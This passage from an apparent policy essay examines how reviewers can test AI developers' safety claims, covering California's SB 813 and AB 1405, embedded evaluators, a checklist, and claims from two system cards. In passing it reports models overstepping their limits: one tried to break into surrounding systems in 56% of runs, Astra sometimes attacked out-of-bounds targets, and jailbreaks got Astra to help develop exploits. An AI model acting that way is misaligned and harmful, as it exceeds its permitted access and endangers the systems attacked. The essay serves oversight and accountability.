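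| New York and Illinois | Nothing yet under their new laws | The laws start in January 2027, and Illinois's audits in 2028 |
| Verifiers under SB 813 | Nothing yet | California has until January 2028 to write the rules |
| Auditors under AB 1405 | Refuse to endorse it | The law regulates auditors, and a developer's cooperation depends on other laws or a contract |
| Outside and embedded evaluators | Withhold agreement and, if their terms allow, publish the reason | Their access depends on the company |

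Nobody on this list has the FDA's power to refuse a filing before a release. Only people inside the companies could do so now. OpenAI's leadership, for example, could refuse to consider a launch until the internal case for it was complete.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designation. A California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary. No developer has to hire a verifier, so a verifier's main power will be to refuse its endorsement.

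The verifier will risk losing its designation if it endorses bare assurances. Under its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, the agency must consider misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence. The developer may pay the verifier, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

An earlier version of the bill would have had a new state commission publish standards for the assessments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the signed law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency could still make rejecting unexplained conclusions a criterion for verifiers. If it doesn't, a developer can look for the most lenient verifier. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

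SB 813 also provides that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit in line with one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Because the provision refers to the performance of the audit and not its findings, a developer's claim that "an independent organization audited our model" could itself become a conclusory assurance unless courts insist on reading the report.

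AB 1405 covers a wider group, people who offer or conduct AI audits. It sets up a state registry and requires them to register, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. CIO Dive reports that the registry has standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards may improve auditors' reports, but registration does not by itself oblige a developer to answer an auditor's questions.

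On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. After that pledge, OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo and three other groups.

These evaluators may see far more than the public, but a company can pledge to admit them without agreeing to wait for them. They can return a safety case or hold up a release only if their agreement with the company gives them that power. The companies could also easily promise never to describe a claim as independently reviewed while an embedded evaluator lists it as unsupported.

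### A short checklist

A reviewer who wants to test one claim can ask six questions:

1. What exactly does the developer claim, and for what decision?
2. What facts does it give?
3. Why do those facts support the claim?
4. What result would have changed its answer?
5. Which doubts does it raise, and how does it answer them?
6. What has it withheld, and why?

If the answer to a question is missing, the reviewer should also ask whether the developer had a good reason to leave it out.

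### Anthropic's finding on acceleration

In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic writes that its own measurements have not revealed "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops its models. The worry is that AI models could speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. The check below covers the summary, because many readers will stop there. A reviewer who found gaps would check whether the full section on AI research fills them before listing them as unsupported.

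Anthropic gives a number, which improves on its July statement that Opus 5 "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration." But the summary does not define "sustained" or give the baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold is crossed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic works twice as fast as a year ago and that extra staff and computing power alone would have made it 1.25 times as fast. AI then accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6 (2 ÷ 1.25), which is below the threshold. But if AI had already made the company 1.3 times as fast a year ago, AI's total effect is about 2.1 (1.3 × 1.6), which is above the threshold.

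The summary mentions external testing and "internal measures" but doesn't name any of the measures. METR (2026) describes its part of the external testing in a text that also appears in the card. METR had access to the model through an API (the interface that programmers use) for 10 business days and gave it five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

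An internal measure supports the finding only if it would have detected a doubling, and the summary does not explain why it would have. The external tests provide less support than readers might assume. METR asked whether AI was "dramatically" accelerating research at Anthropic, and relied mainly on what the model could do on difficult tasks. It wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings can be consistent with Anthropic's without distinguishing a speed-up of 1.8 times from one of 2.2 times.

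A measured, lasting doubling caused by AI would contradict the finding. This is a real test, but outsiders cannot apply it without knowing the measures and the baseline.

The summary does not discuss how Anthropic separated the effect of AI from that of more staff or computing power. This became more important in November, when METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's report does not refute the September finding, since it came later and AI may have caused only part of the increase. But the finding now depends heavily on how much of the increase was "attributable" to AI.

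Anthropic later argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help competitors. That could justify keeping the underlying figures secret, but not omitting the baseline, the meaning of "sustained" or a general description of the measures, all of which would fit in two sentences.

A reviewer should return this claim for amendment if the full section does not answer these questions, but has no reason to assume the claim is false. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR drafted it and approved the final text.

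### OpenAI's finding on safeguards

OpenAI wrote two days before releasing Astra that it believed the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The system card's safeguards section gives the public version of the argument. The table covers that section's treatment of cyber risk.

| Question | What OpenAI states | What is missing | Is the gap justified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
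| Claim | The safeguards are sufficient for public launch, against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorized actions | How much risk "sufficiently" leaves | Partly: nobody can give a reliable probability, but OpenAI could describe a result it would not accept |
| Facts | Astra alone refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks; old jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits; four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria | How long the four firms worked and how many attacks they tried | No: these numbers would not help an attacker |
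| Reasons | Several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses | Why the layers together are enough for a model at the Critical level | No |
| What would have changed the answer | No test result that would have blocked the launch | The result itself | No |
| Doubts | The monitor may miss misbehaviour or act too late, and it cannot automatically pause some API requests | Why the risk is acceptable despite these gaps | Mostly not: OpenAI has already disclosed the gaps |
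| Withheld material | An internal Safeguards Report has details that could help attackers | Which conclusions depend on those details | No: an index could show this |

OpenAI gives plenty of facts here, including some that count against it, so the claim is not conclusory in the way that "we deployed filters" is. OpenAI also says that its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The difficulty is getting from the facts to that conclusion.

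OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. In the passage describing them, OpenAI says that it put mitigations in place and continues to test them, but does not say how well they had worked by the release. OpenAI should keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could have said how many it found and what fraction still worked after the mitigations.

OpenAI's reasoning is more complete for biology than for computer attacks. It argues that a novice would need repeated, tailored help to make a weapon, so one answer that gets past the safeguards is less worrying. A biologist can dispute that claim. The argument may not apply to computer attacks, because a single exploit that spreads by itself could do enormous damage. OpenAI lists such an exploit among its catastrophic scenarios and says it gives some weight to narrow failures that enable one important step.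 But it does not explain why its safeguards make a single success unlikely enough.

A reviewer should also ask how OpenAI reconciles two results on unauthorized actions. In OpenAI's test, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of runs. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, however, Astra sometimes attacked targets that were out of bounds. Differences in the instructions and settings may explain the gap, but the claim that the safeguards are sufficient has to hold in both settings.

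For this claim, a reviewer should keep the facts, disregard the word "sufficient" for now, and ask OpenAI what result would have stopped the launch, what retesting the new jailbreaks showed, and which conclusions rely on the internal report. OpenAI could probably answer all three questions without helping an attacker.

### Objections

Engineers who have worked with safety cases will worry that checklists create paperwork, as they did before the Nimrod accident. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". A completeness check alone would not prevent this, because a team can fill in every box without thinking. The reviewer should also pick one or two important claims, without telling the developer in advance which ones, and trace them to the original test records.

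That kind of work is expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the credits free. They made up much of the budget, and METR's main tool was an OpenAI model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A reviewer who can trace only a few claims has to choose those that the conclusion depends on.

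A developer could also respond to demands for detail by burying a weak argument in a long document. Judges have a rule against this. In *United States v. Dunkel* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to consider an argument that a party had merely asserted, explaining that "judges are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs." A reviewer could allow appendices of any length but require a two-page summary of the argument, with a page reference for each piece of evidence, and disregard anything the summary doesn't cite.

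Review could also slow releases, and delay does harm if a model would help people defend their computers. But a developer can answer most of the checklist before testing ends, because it should already know its claim, its thresholds and its reasons. The system also keeps changing during a slow review, and Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and shorter reviews when a company releases a model or has a serious incident. That would also shorten the wait before each launch.

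The cost of review falls hardest on small companies, since OpenAI can afford $400,000 far more easily than a start-up can. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's position that federal safety requirements should apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. OpenAI has an interest in the rules, but this limit would spare its smaller competitors. SB 813 also directs the state agency to accept, where practicable, reports a company has already written for similar requirements. A small company can keep its costs down by claiming less, but if it says its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, readers need the same reasons from it as from OpenAI.

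The hardest objection to answer is that strict rules discourage publication. If reviewers punish unsupported claims but ignore silence, developers are safest publishing an empty system card. Reviewers can reduce this incentive by treating a missing assessment at least as severely as a poor one, for example by presuming that the risk exists in both cases. They can also let developers amend a claim before publicly calling it unsupported. Where disclosure is voluntary and nobody can impose the presumption, critics can still add companies that published nothing to their lists.
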